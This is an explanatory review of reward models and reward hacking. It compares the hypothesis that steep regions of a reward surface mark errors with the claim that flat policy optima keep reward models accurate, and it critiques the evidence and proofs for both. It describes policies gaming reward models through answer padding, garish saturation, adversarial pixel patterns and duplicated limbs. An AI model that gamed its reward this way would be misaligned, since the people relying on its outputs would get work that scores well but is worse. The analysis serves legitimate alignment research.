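# Flat and sharp reward surfaces: does a reward model track human preference better where it is smooth?

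## Reward models and the surfaces that can be flat or sharp

A reward model is a neural network that takes an output, such as a paragraph of text or a picture, and returns a single number estimating how much people would like it. Developers train the network on human comparisons of outputs. They then train a second model, called the policy, to produce outputs that score well. The score, usually written r, only approximates the human judgement, written r*, so a policy can produce outputs that score highly but people dislike.

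Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, hypothesised that a reward model for images is most reliable where small changes to a picture barely change its score, and least reliable where they change it steeply. Other papers use "flat" and "sharp" for different mathematical objects, and evidence about one need not carry over to another.

### Learning a score from comparisons

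Most people can pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) illustrate this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, with an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. The user preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source.

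The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links such choices to scores. It makes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the predicted probability that a person prefers the Ramaphosa answer is 0.82. The Bradley-Terry loss for this pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice. The loss is 0.20 if the person preferred the Ramaphosa answer and 1.70 if they preferred the Zuma answer. Training adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers) to lower the average loss over thousands of pairs. The prediction and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5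 would give the same results.

For text, the network is often a pretrained language model. Developers replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number.

### Training a policy on the score

When the output is a picture, it is a grid of numbers, and the reward model is a differentiable function of those numbers. Software can therefore compute how much the score would rise or fall for a tiny change in each pixel value. Together, these slopes form the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase. Its length, the gradient norm, measures how steep the score is at that point. Several methods for training image generators pass this gradient back through the picture to the generator's parameters, then adjust the parameters to make the next picture score higher. Kim and Sim study methods of this kind. Other image methods do not use the pixel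 gradient and resemble those used for language models.

Text consists of discrete words, which can't be changed by tiny amounts, so a language model learns from sampled answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant in which the policy writes several answers to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3. The update then lowers the probability of the answers that scored 1 and 2, leaves the one that scored 3 alone, and raises the probability of the one that scored 6.

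An image generator trained on pixel gradients follows the slope of the reward score directly, so a steep, mistaken slope pushes it in the wrong direction at every step. Training a language model doesn't use that slope, so a narrow region of undeserved high scores affects training only if the model happens to sample an answer from it.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is a rise in the reward score without a matching rise in true preference. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for optimisation that raises the score while making the output worse by the true standard. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that a reward model may learn that longer answers tend to win comparisons. A policy can then raise its score by padding its answers, which is a common form of reward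 hacking. Reward hacking is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start to aim at it.

Tracking this effect with human judges would take a very large number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a gold reward model, a strong 6-billion-parameter reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained much smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked both scores. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

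They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far the policy's probabilities over outputs have moved from those of the starting policy and equals zero when the two agree. The simplest method they tried was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed the curve

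gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on such things as the size of the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula on data for n up to 1,000 and then checked it at n up to 60,000.

The pattern has held up with newer models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The highest achievable gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of that number, which rises by only about 40% over this range. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and fall when the score comes from a written list of criteria. In a medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%. However, a gold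 reward model is itself a network, so agreement with it does not establish agreement with people.

The usual safeguard uses the same measure of distance. Developers subtract from the reward a KL penalty proportional to the policy's KL divergence from a reference model, normally the one that training started from. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind that the reward model saw in training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked much like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. They warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some recent projects have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based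 rewards.

The fall in the gold score is also evidence about the kind of errors the small model makes. Gao and colleagues worked out that if the small model's score were simply the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, optimisation would partly select for noise, but the gold score would still rise, only more slowly than the small model's. Since it fell, either the noise is less well-behaved than that or the errors have some structure that optimisation exploits. Two candidates for that structure are steepness and distance from the training data, since an optimised policy produces kinds of answers that were rare among the comparisons.

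### Four surfaces

A surface here is a graph, in many dimensions, of how one number depends on a set of others. It is flat at a point if small changes to the set hardly change that number, and sharp if they change it a lot. Papers on reward hacking deal with at least four such surfaces.

| What changes slightly | What one measures |
|---|---|
| The output, such as the pixels of a picture | The reward model's score for that output |
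| The policy's parameters | The average score of the outputs that the policy produces |
| The reward model's parameters | The score of an output that stays the same |
| The parameters of whichever network is in training | That network's training loss |

**The score over outputs** is the reward surface in Kim and Sim's hypothesis. In a toy version, a single number x, from 0 to 10, describes everything about an output that can vary. The score peaks at 5 twice, on a broad hill at x = 3 and on a narrow spike at x = 8.

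```
score
5              *                   *
4            *   *                 *
3          *       *               *
2        *           *             *
1      *               *           *
0  ***                   *******************
   0   1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9   10  x
```

The hill and the spike are equally high, so an optimiser that compares only their heights would not favour either. They differ greatly in reward sharpness, which is how far the score can fall when the output changes slightly. Within a distance of 0.1 from the top, the score drops by 0.2 on the hill and by all 5 points on the spike. The gradient norm, which here is the number of points lost per unit of distance from the top, is 2 on the sides of the hill and 50 on the sides of the spike.

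Lipschitz continuity turns this into a rule. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if its value never changes by more than L times the distance moved. The hill meets this condition with L = 2, while the spike needs L = 50. If true preference also met it with L = 2, people's liking for the outputs at x = 8 and x = 8.1 could differ by at most 0.2, so a reward model that scored them 5 points apart would be wrong about at least one of them. This inference depends on the assumption that human preference is that smooth.

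The worry about spikes comes from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network gives a different answer. Kim and Sim regard reward hacking in image generators as the same phenomenon, with the generator supplying the small changes. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a rough counterpart in text, where edits that keep the meaning still reverse which of two answers a reward model scores higher. However, a small change is much harder to define for text than for pixels, because changing one word can alter a sentence's meaning a little or a lot.

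**The average score over the policy's parameters.** Here the reward model stays fixed and the policy changes. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call a maximum flat when the average reward stays the same for every parameter change up to a given size. In one of their tests, an agent had to reach a goal past two obstacles with a very narrow gap between them. Ordinary training produced a short path close to the obstacles, and training for flatness produced one with a safer margin. The reward in that task is part of the simulation, so the test covers tolerance of small errors in action, but not whether flatness protects against errors in a learned reward. Ackermann and colleagues claim that it does for language models, and they propose reaching flatter regions through gradient regularisation, a penalty on the gradient norm during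 training.

The terms here are easy to confuse. Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, use "reward surface" for the average return as a function of the policy's parameters. They mapped this surface for 27 standard test environments and found frequent sudden drops. *Policy sharpness* is a safer name for how far the average score falls when the policy's parameters change slightly. Flatness on this surface can also be a problem. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, use "flat landscape" for a training objective with so little slope that the policy barely improves.

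**The score over the reward model's own parameters.** Ono and colleagues hold the sampled answers fixed and consider how much the reward model would have to change before an answer moved from above its group's average to below it. Training would then discourage the answer instead of encouraging it. For changes to the reward model's last layer, this critical amount is the answer's distance in score from the group average, divided by the distance between the answer's internal representation and the group's average representation. If two answers both score 0.5 above average, but one has a representation 1 unit from the group's and the other 10 units, the critical amounts are 0.5 and 0.05, and the method gives the second answer less weight. A small value means that a slightly different reward model, perhaps one trained on a slightly different set of comparisons, might have scored the same answer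 below average. The value doesn't show whether a slightly different answer would have scored differently.

**The training loss over the parameters of the network being trained** is the surface that most of the older literature on flatness studies, usually for image classifiers. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method known as SAM. At each step, SAM estimates which nearby parameter setting has the highest loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. This steers training towards regions where the loss is low at nearby settings too. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, SAM reduced one network's error on unseen images from 2.2% to 1.6%.

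Researchers have since applied SAM to language models. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) uses it in reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses it with a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. When a policy trains by reinforcement learning, its loss is essentially the negative of the average score, so a flat loss is nearly the same as low policy sharpness. A reward model trains on a Bradley-Terry loss instead, and a flat minimum of that loss does not guarantee that the score is smooth over outputs.

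### The question

The toy drawing does not show which of its two peaks is the mistake. The spike may be a flaw in the reward model that no person would endorse. It may also be correct, since changing one digit can make the right answer to a sum wrong, and the score should drop just as sharply. The hill may reflect what people like, or it may be a broad error, such as a steady bonus for length, that no small change to the output would expose. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the score with true preference, or a credible stand-in for it, in both steep and flat places. This comparison would also test whether a reward model's errors are concentrated where its surface is steep.

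## The case that steep parts of the reward surface are where the model is wrong

At CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference, Kim and Sim presented the hypothesis that steepness signals error. Their reasons come mostly from research on image classifiers, and their direct evidence is a correlation observed while training one image generator.

### Why a policy would find steep errors

If people can't tell two pictures apart, they like them equally, so a reward model that gives the two very different scores has made a mistake. Training does little to prevent this because people compare visibly different pictures, so the training data has no examples of near-copies that deserve the same score.

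These errors can be large because a picture contains so many numbers. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432, each usually with 256 possible brightness levels. Suppose changing any one number by one level changes the score by only 0.00001. Shifting every number by one level in the favourable direction, which nobody would notice, then raises the score by about 7.9 points. Attackers look for such shifts by following the network's gradient. Training a policy on pixel gradients follows the gradient too, which is why Kim and Sim liken the policy to an attacker.

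Networks that predict human ratings have this weakness. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models*, studied networks that estimate the average quality rating people would give a photograph. They showed that if an attacker may change every pixel value by at most ε, the predicted rating can move by about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, the same sum as in the example above. They trained four such networks with a penalty on steepness, and the predictions moved less under attack. They assumed that people would rate the altered photographs the same as the originals, and chose attacks that kept most of the altered photographs similar to the originals by a standard measure.

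Flattening the networks with this penalty made their ratings harder to manipulate, but it also lowered the rank correlation between predicted and human ratings on unaltered photographs. The correlation fell for all four networks, by between 0.005 and 0.040.

### What happens when a classifier becomes flatter

The usual defence for classifiers is adversarial training. At each step, software searches for the small change to an image that most increases the classifier's loss, and the classifier then trains on the altered image with its original label. This flattens the classifier's response to changes of that size. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports that the gradients of adversarially trained networks also line up much better with features that people notice, such as edges, and this side effect gives Kim and Sim's hypothesis much of its appeal.

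The difference becomes obvious after many steps along the gradient. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, changed a picture's pixels step by step to raise a network's score for another category. An ordinary network produced a grainy version of the original picture, while an adversarially trained one produced a picture that looked like the target category. Randomised smoothing, another way to make a classifier robust, gave results similar to those from adversarial training, so the effect probably doesn't depend on one training method. The pictures often lacked overall coherence, though. For example, one meant to show a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

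Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, had worked out what smoothing guarantees. Their method adds random noise to an image many times and takes the answer that the classifier gives most often. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same for every change to the image shorter than

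R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that length could alter one value by 0.64 or 10,000 values by 0.0064 each. The guarantee covers stability and not correctness, since a smoothed classifier can give the same wrong answer throughout the radius. More noise also costs accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% to 44% as σ rose from 0.25 to 1.

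Kim and Sim took from this work the idea of flattening a network without retraining it. The theorem applies to any classifier, but ordinary classifiers may do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images first. Smoothing averages over a neighbourhood, while Kim and Sim's flattened reward is the lowest score in it. Neither operation changes the gradient of a straight slope, however steep, because the average there equals the original score and the minimum is lower by the same amount everywhere. Both do change narrow features such as the spike in the toy drawing.

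*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) is the closest precedent for using a flatter network to steer an image generator. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. In classifier guidance, a classifier's gradient pushes each step towards a requested category, much as a reward model's gradient pushes a generator towards a high score during training. Kawar, Ganz and Elad compared an ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one on 200 pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same random seed. People gave 5,018 answers about which picture was more realistic and closer to its description. They preferred the adversarially trained classifier's picture in 40.4% of answers and the ordinary classifier's in 32.4%, and expressed no preference in the rest.

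That gain is modest. On a standard measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better, pictures made without guidance scored 5.91. The ordinary classifier lowered this to 2.97, and the adversarially trained one to 2.85. The ordinary classifier's gradients were therefore quite useful, even though its surface was presumably steeper.

Kawar and colleagues also give a reason to distrust the gradients of an ordinary classifier. They repeat a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that these gradients can change arbitrarily while the classifier's loss and accuracy stay the same. Adversarial training prevents this because the loss then also depends on the classifier's outputs near each training image.

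### Which steps carry over to reward models

The point about gradients carries over, at least in outline. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the scores of the compared pictures, so it doesn't determine the slopes around them. A reward model could therefore predict people's choices well and still have meaningless gradients. The proof does not address whether actual reward models are like this.

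Some evidence comes from CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a caption and is the starting point for several reward models. *CLIPAG* (2023) reports that CLIP also acquires gradients that make sense to people after adversarial training. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that such models can improve automatic measures of how alike two pictures look. These results concern caption matching and visual similarity, not whether people like a picture. Kim and Sim did not train an adversarially robust reward model, which they considered impractical because it would need a more expressive network and more labelled data. They therefore extrapolate from classifiers when they claim that a reward model's gradients follow human judgement better where its surface is flat.

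Even for classifiers, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) found that gradients match natural image structure best at a moderate level of robustness and less well above it.

A robust classifier can also place the boundary between categories differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two disputed categories. The four classifiers used to make the pictures each matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be near 50%, because exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers matches each choice, so the more informative result is that no classifier did much better than the others. Another 17 robust classifiers that weren't used to make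 the pictures agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

The comparison between a policy and an attacker is also inexact. An attacker stays within a small distance of a given picture, while a policy can move far from its starting pictures over thousands of updates. But a policy must use the same parameters for every prompt, so it cannot design a separate pixel pattern for each picture as an attacker can.

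The resulting pictures only partly fit the attacker analogy. *GARDO* (2025) mentions extreme saturation and visual noise as typical ways in which image generators exploit reward models. Visual noise resembles an adversarial pattern, but extreme saturation doesn't, because anyone can see it. A policy can also hack a reward without pixel gradients. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator by reinforcement learning on four reward settings, and in every one it produced structural faults such as duplicated limbs and distorted tennis rackets. The attacker analogy therefore explains at most some of the reward hacking in image generators.

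### Measuring reward sharpness

To test their hypothesis, Kim and Sim defined a sharpness indicator, S1. For each picture x in a set, take the score r(x) and subtract the lowest score within a distance ρ of x. S1 is the average of these drops:

S1 = average over x of [ r(x) − min r(x + ε) ], with ‖ε‖ < ρ

Here ε is a change to the picture's pixel values and ‖ε‖ is its length. Finding the exact minimum would mean searching a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, so they approximate it with a single step. Let g be the gradient of the score at x. For a small change, the score is roughly a straight slope:

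r(x + ε) ≈ r(x) + g · ε

Among all changes of length ρ, the product g · ε is lowest when ε points directly against the gradient. That change is −ρg/‖g‖, and it lowers the score by about ρ‖g‖. Putting it into the definition gives the version that they computed:

S1 ≈ average over x of [ r(x) − r(x − ρg/‖g‖) ]

Suppose a picture has two pixel values, the gradient is (3, 4) and ρ = 0.01. The gradient norm is 5, so the step is (−0.006, −0.008) and the expected drop is 0.05. The reward model then scores the altered picture, and the measured drop can differ from 0.05 if the surface curves. It can't exceed the true worst-case drop, because the altered picture is only one of those within distance ρ. A step of the same length in the opposite direction would raise the score by about 0.05, so measuring drops also gives some indication of how much a policy could gain from tiny changes.

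### The correlation with preference

Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used diffusion model, to score well on HPSv2, a reward model for images. They used DRaFT-K, which passes the reward gradient back through only the last K denoising steps, and set K to 1. Stable Diffusion took 50 steps to make each image, and its standard training run had 2,500 updates with 32 images in each.

During training they tracked S1 alongside scores from PickScore and ImageReward, two reward models that were not used in the training, as proxies for true preference. S1 had a Pearson correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward, so both scores tended to be lower when the generator's pictures lay in steeper parts of HPSv2's surface. In a straight-line fit, S1 would account for about 64% of the variation in PickScore and 45% of that in ImageReward.

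These correlations are strong and have the sign the hypothesis predicts. They would be hard to explain if steepness were unrelated to what changed during training, but many other things also changed.

#### One run

HPSv2 stays fixed while the generator trains, so S1 can change only because the pictures do, and they become less like the generator's initial pictures as training goes on. If S1 drifts upwards over the run and PickScore drifts downwards, the two will correlate strongly even if they are otherwise unrelated. The same is true of PickScore and anything else that rises steadily during training, such as the total electricity used. For example, if S1 is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at five successive checkpoints and PickScore is 21.0, 20.9, 20.8, 20.7 and 20.6, their correlation is −1.

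A more serious alternative explanation than steepness is distance from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with language models, the gold score eventually fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The same could happen here, with S1 rising only because unfamiliar pictures tend to lie in steeper places. Correlating the changes from one checkpoint to the next would remove a steady trend. Comparing steep and flat pictures for the same prompt at the same checkpoint would be better still, because the hypothesis is about particular places on the surface and S1 is an average over all the pictures.

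The scores at the end of training further complicate the evidence. Kim and Sim report them for the same generator and method on two sets of prompts, and describe the outcome as mild reward hacking.

| Prompts | Score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrawBench | PickScore | 21.02 | 20.96 |
| DrawBench | ImageReward | −0.147 | −0.062 |
| HPD | PickScore | 20.55 | 20.67 |
| HPD | ImageReward | −0.069 | 0.126 |

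Three of the four scores went up, so by these measures the training mostly improved the pictures. That makes it an odd example of a policy climbing into regions that people dislike. A negative correlation is still possible, for instance if both scores rose early and then fell partway back as S1 grew.

#### The choice of one step

Kim and Sim used a single step partly for speed. They also say in a footnote that several steps are possible but that one step "correlates best with generalization performance". Choosing a measure by how well it correlates tends to exaggerate the correlation, especially when the same data are used for both the choice and the test.

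The footnote's result is also puzzling, because taking several steps should give a better estimate of the worst-case drop in the definition of S1. If that drop were what makes a reward model unreliable, the better estimate should correlate at least as well. Perhaps the steepness at the picture itself matters more than the worst score nearby, or the difference was chance.

#### Reward models in place of people

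Kim and Sim acknowledge that PickScore and ImageReward are not people. Their reply is that reward models can check one another if they have different weaknesses, so that one makes up for what another misses. Write PickScore as true preference plus an error, r* + e. Its covariance with S1, the quantity behind the correlation, then has two parts:

cov(S1, PickScore) = cov(S1, r*) + cov(S1, e)

The reply works if the second part is small, meaning that PickScore's own errors do not rise or fall with S1 during the run. Having different weaknesses from HPSv2 does not guarantee this.

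Colour is a case where the models differ. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used nine reward models to train generators that fill in missing parts of pictures. HPSv2 was biased towards bright light, rich detail and vivid colours, while PickScore was biased the opposite way. If a policy exploits HPSv2 by making everything garish, PickScore should fall, which would reveal the exploit. However, PickScore may also fall when the pictures become more vivid in a way that people enjoy. If vivid, detailed pictures lie in steeper parts of HPSv2's surface, PickScore would correlate negatively with steepness even with no change in true preference.

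ImageReward makes that explanation less likely, since it also shows a negative correlation but has less in common with HPSv2 than PickScore does. HPSv2 and PickScore both start from CLIP, while ImageReward starts from BLIP, and *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes it as putting more emphasis than PickScore on whether a picture matches its prompt. For colour to explain both correlations, ImageReward would also have to score vivid pictures lower. Its correlation is weaker than PickScore's, possibly because it is less closely related to HPSv2, but a single run can't establish that.

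The models share a weakness in detecting structural faults. Hong and colleagues tested reward models on 202 pairs of pictures, each with one sound picture and one with a visible fault. The version of HPS they tested scored the sound picture higher in 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. The figure was 68% for ImageReward, counting ties as half, and only 42% for a popular model of aesthetic appeal. A policy that gained score on HPSv2 while adding extra limbs might therefore lose little on ImageReward. ImageReward scores would then understate the fall in true preference, and the correlation with S1 could come out too weak or too strong, depending on whether the faulty pictures lie in steep or flat places.

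Averaging the choices of several reward models can cancel opposite errors. In *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), it gave results between the extremes of HPSv2 and PickScore on brightness, composition and colour. But averaging can't remove an error that all the models make. Human judgements would avoid this problem. Kim and Sim asked 17 people to compare pictures, but only to see whether their training method, RSA-FT, improved the results, not whether people disliked the pictures with high sharpness.

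## The case that flat policy optima keep the reward model accurate

Kim and Sim measure steepness over a picture's pixels, while Ackermann and colleagues (ICML 2026) look for it in the policy's parameters. This suits language models, because you can change a parameter slightly but not a word.

Their method leaves the reward model alone and tries to train a policy whose outputs the reward model judges correctly. Ideally, training would maximise

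average score − γ × Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of the policy's own outputs

where γ sets how much accuracy counts. Computing this loss would take fresh human comparisons throughout training, so Ackermann and colleagues replace it with the squared gradient norm of the average score, which needs no human input. They justify the replacement with a chain of reasoning. Penalising the gradient norm leads training to flat optima in the policy's parameters. Around such an optimum, the score is also flat over outputs, so nearly identical outputs rarely get very different scores. If true preference is Lipschitz continuous, every pair that does is an error.

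### Penalising the gradient norm

Write J(φ) for the average score of a policy with parameters φ. Gradient regularisation maximises

J(φ) − (γ/2) × ‖∇J(φ)‖²

Following this objective directly requires the gradient of a gradient, which is expensive. Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, studied a cheaper estimate that needs only two ordinary gradients. Treat −J as the loss. Compute its gradient g₁ at the current parameters, move the parameters a little way uphill to φ + εg₁, and compute the gradient g₂ there. The update then uses

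g₁ + γ × (g₂ − g₁)/ε

For example, if the loss is 2φ² and φ = 1, the slope is 4. With ε = 0.01, the parameter moves to 1.04, where the slope is 4.16. The estimate is (4.16 − 4)/0.01 = 16, which is exactly the derivative of half the squared slope. If γ equals ε, the formula reduces to g₂ alone, which is the SAM update except for the length of the uphill step. Ackermann and colleagues set both to 0.001 in their mathematics experiments, so the update in those runs was very close to SAM.

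The extra gradient adds little time to training. In one of their set-ups, it lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. They kept the added time small by computing both gradients on the same sampled answers.

This shortcut changes what the method penalises. The average score depends on how often the policy produces each answer. Moving the parameters changes those frequencies, but g₂ omits this change. The resulting error shrinks in proportion to ε, and because g₂ − g₁ shrinks at the same rate, dividing by ε doesn't remove the error. In the simplest case, a policy with one parameter chooses between two fixed answers, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score. On reused answers, g₁ and g₂ are then identical, so the penalty has no effect, however steep the surface is. A language model chooses many words in a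 row, so g₂ − g₁ is not zero, but it still isn't the gradient of the penalty.

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that reusing answers introduces some bias. In a comparison with one random seed per setting, they found that reuse gave a better final policy than correcting for the changed frequencies or sampling new answers. They attribute the poor result with new answers to noisier gradients. But if the method works because it penalizes the gradient norm, a less biased estimate of the penalty should have helped.

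#### Does the penalty lead to flat optima?

*Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, a paper on supervised learning, gives the usual argument that it does.

According to that 2022 paper, the losses at two nearby parameter settings differ by at most the distance between the settings times the gradient norm at some point in between. The gradient norm therefore acts as a local Lipschitz constant, and lowering it should make the surface flatter.

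The gradient norm at a single point doesn't measure how far the flatness extends. A narrow peak with a rounded tip has zero gradient at the tip, just as a broad hill does at its top. Karakida and colleagues note a related problem in supervised learning, where the gradient norm always reaches zero once the training loss does, so its final value can't easily distinguish good solutions from bad ones.

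The penalty can still matter on the way to the optimum. Updates based on samples keep moving the parameters off the peak, and the gradient norm a short distance away is larger if the peak is narrow, so narrow peaks incur a larger penalty on average. This makes a preference for flat optima plausible, and experiments on image classifiers support it. But Ackermann and colleagues don't prove that their penalty produces the kind of flatness that the rest of their argument depends on.

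### From the policy's parameters to its outputs

They call a maximum flat, with radius E and tolerance c, if no parameter change of length E or less lowers the average score by more than c. Lee and Yoon had used the stricter condition c = 0.

Both papers assume a Gaussian policy. For each prompt or situation, such a policy computes a mean output, a list of numbers such as the forces on a robot's joints, and adds random noise drawn from a bell curve. A small parameter change moves the mean by approximately the Jacobian times that change. The Jacobian is the matrix of slopes of each output number with respect to each parameter. Moving the mean has the same effect as adding a fixed shift to every output, so if the average score stays about the same after the parameter change, it also stays about the same after the corresponding shift in outputs.

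Lee and Yoon tested the link on simulated walking and running robots. They trained one set of policies with a standard algorithm, PPO, and another with PPO and SAM, then added random noise to the robots' actions. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the noise reduced the PPO policy's reward by 69% and the SAM policy's by 24%. On Walker2d, the reductions were 88% and 60%.

Adding random noise to the reward during training reduced the ordinary policy's result on HalfCheetah by 23% and the SAM policy's by 8%, when both were tested on the true reward. Training on a noisy reward is closer to learning from an imperfect reward model, but the noise averaged zero, so it contained no consistent error for a policy to exploit.

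#### A gap in the proof

Lee and Yoon's proof uses the wrong measure of the Jacobian. They correctly show that parameter changes of length E can move the mean output by at most the Jacobian's norm times E. They then conclude that the policy tolerates every output shift of that size, but the norm describes only the direction in which outputs respond most to the parameters.

Suppose a policy has two parameters and two output numbers. The first parameter moves the first number by 10 per unit, and the second parameter moves the second number by 0.1 per unit. Parameter changes of up to E = 0.1 can then shift the first number by up to 1 but the second by only 0.01. The Jacobian's norm is 10, so according to the proof, the policy tolerates any output shift up to 1. Yet the score could collapse if the second number shifted by 0.02, even if the policy is flat in its parameters.

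For small changes, flatness guarantees only a radius of E times the Jacobian's smallest singular value, which measures the response in the least responsive direction. Here that value is 0.1 and the radius is 0.01. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the Jacobian has full row rank, meaning that parameter changes can move the mean output in every direction. This makes the smallest singular value positive, so their version of the step can be repaired. But they keep the norm-based limit, which can greatly overstate the radius.

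Lee and Yoon's result also has a gap for tasks with many steps. A single parameter change shifts the actions at all steps together, but their definition of a robust policy allows a different shift at each step. Flatness in the parameters therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to every combination of shifts.

#### Sharp pairs

Ackermann and colleagues call a policy pairwise robust if it rarely produces two outputs for the same prompt that lie within a distance δ of each other but differ in score by more than K. Their first proposition gives an upper bound on the probability of such a pair near a flat maximum. It assumes that the reward model is smooth, meaning that the slope of its score changes by at most M per unit of distance between outputs.

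The proof starts at the policy's mean output. Suppose that the average score falls by at most c when the outputs shift by up to D. If the slope were too steep, moving a distance D downhill would lower the average score by more than c. This limits the slope, and an allowance for the policy's noise gives

G = c/D + MD/2 + Mz

where G is the steepest possible slope of the score at the mean output and z is the average size of the noise. Farther out, the slope can grow by M per unit of distance. It therefore stays below K/δ within a radius

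r = (K/δ − G)/M

and two outputs inside that radius can't form a sharp pair. At least one output must fall outside it, so the probability of a sharp pair is at most twice the probability that the noise exceeds r.

If each output is a single number, M = 1, D = 0.2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, then z is about 0.08. In this example, a pair is sharp if its outputs are within 0.1 of each other and their scores differ by more than 0.06. If c = 0.02, then G = 0.28, r = 0.32 and at most 0.3% of pairs are sharp. If c = 0.01, the limit falls to 0.04%, so a flatter maximum appears to give a much better guarantee.

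But that improvement disappears at an exact maximum for a single prompt. The gradient with respect to the parameters is zero there, and because the Jacobian has full row rank, the slope of the average score with respect to the mean output is zero too. The terms c/D and MD/2 are then unnecessary, G is 0.08 for either value of c, and fewer than one pair in a million is sharp. Flatness could still matter if training stopped short of a maximum, or if slopes on different prompts cancelled out in the overall average, but the proof covers only one prompt at a time.

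The guarantee therefore depends mostly on the assumption that the reward model is smooth, so it is weakest for reward models with spikes, which are the ones the hypothesis is about. The slope of the spike in the toy drawing changes from 50 to −50 within a distance of 0.2, so M must be at least 500. For K = 2 and δ = 0.25, the radius r is then at most 0.016. With the same noise as before, the formula gives a negative radius, which means there is no guarantee.

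### Why sharp pairs are errors

The second proposition holds up better. If true preference is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, the two outputs in a sharp pair differ in true preference by at most Lδ, so the reward model is wrong about them whenever K is greater than Lδ.

The cost in accuracy follows from the Bradley-Terry model. Let p be the true probability that a person prefers output A to output B, and q the probability that the reward model predicts. The excess loss is the loss above what a perfect reward model would have, since even a perfect model can't predict every choice. For one pair, it equals the KL divergence between the two predictions:

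excess loss = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

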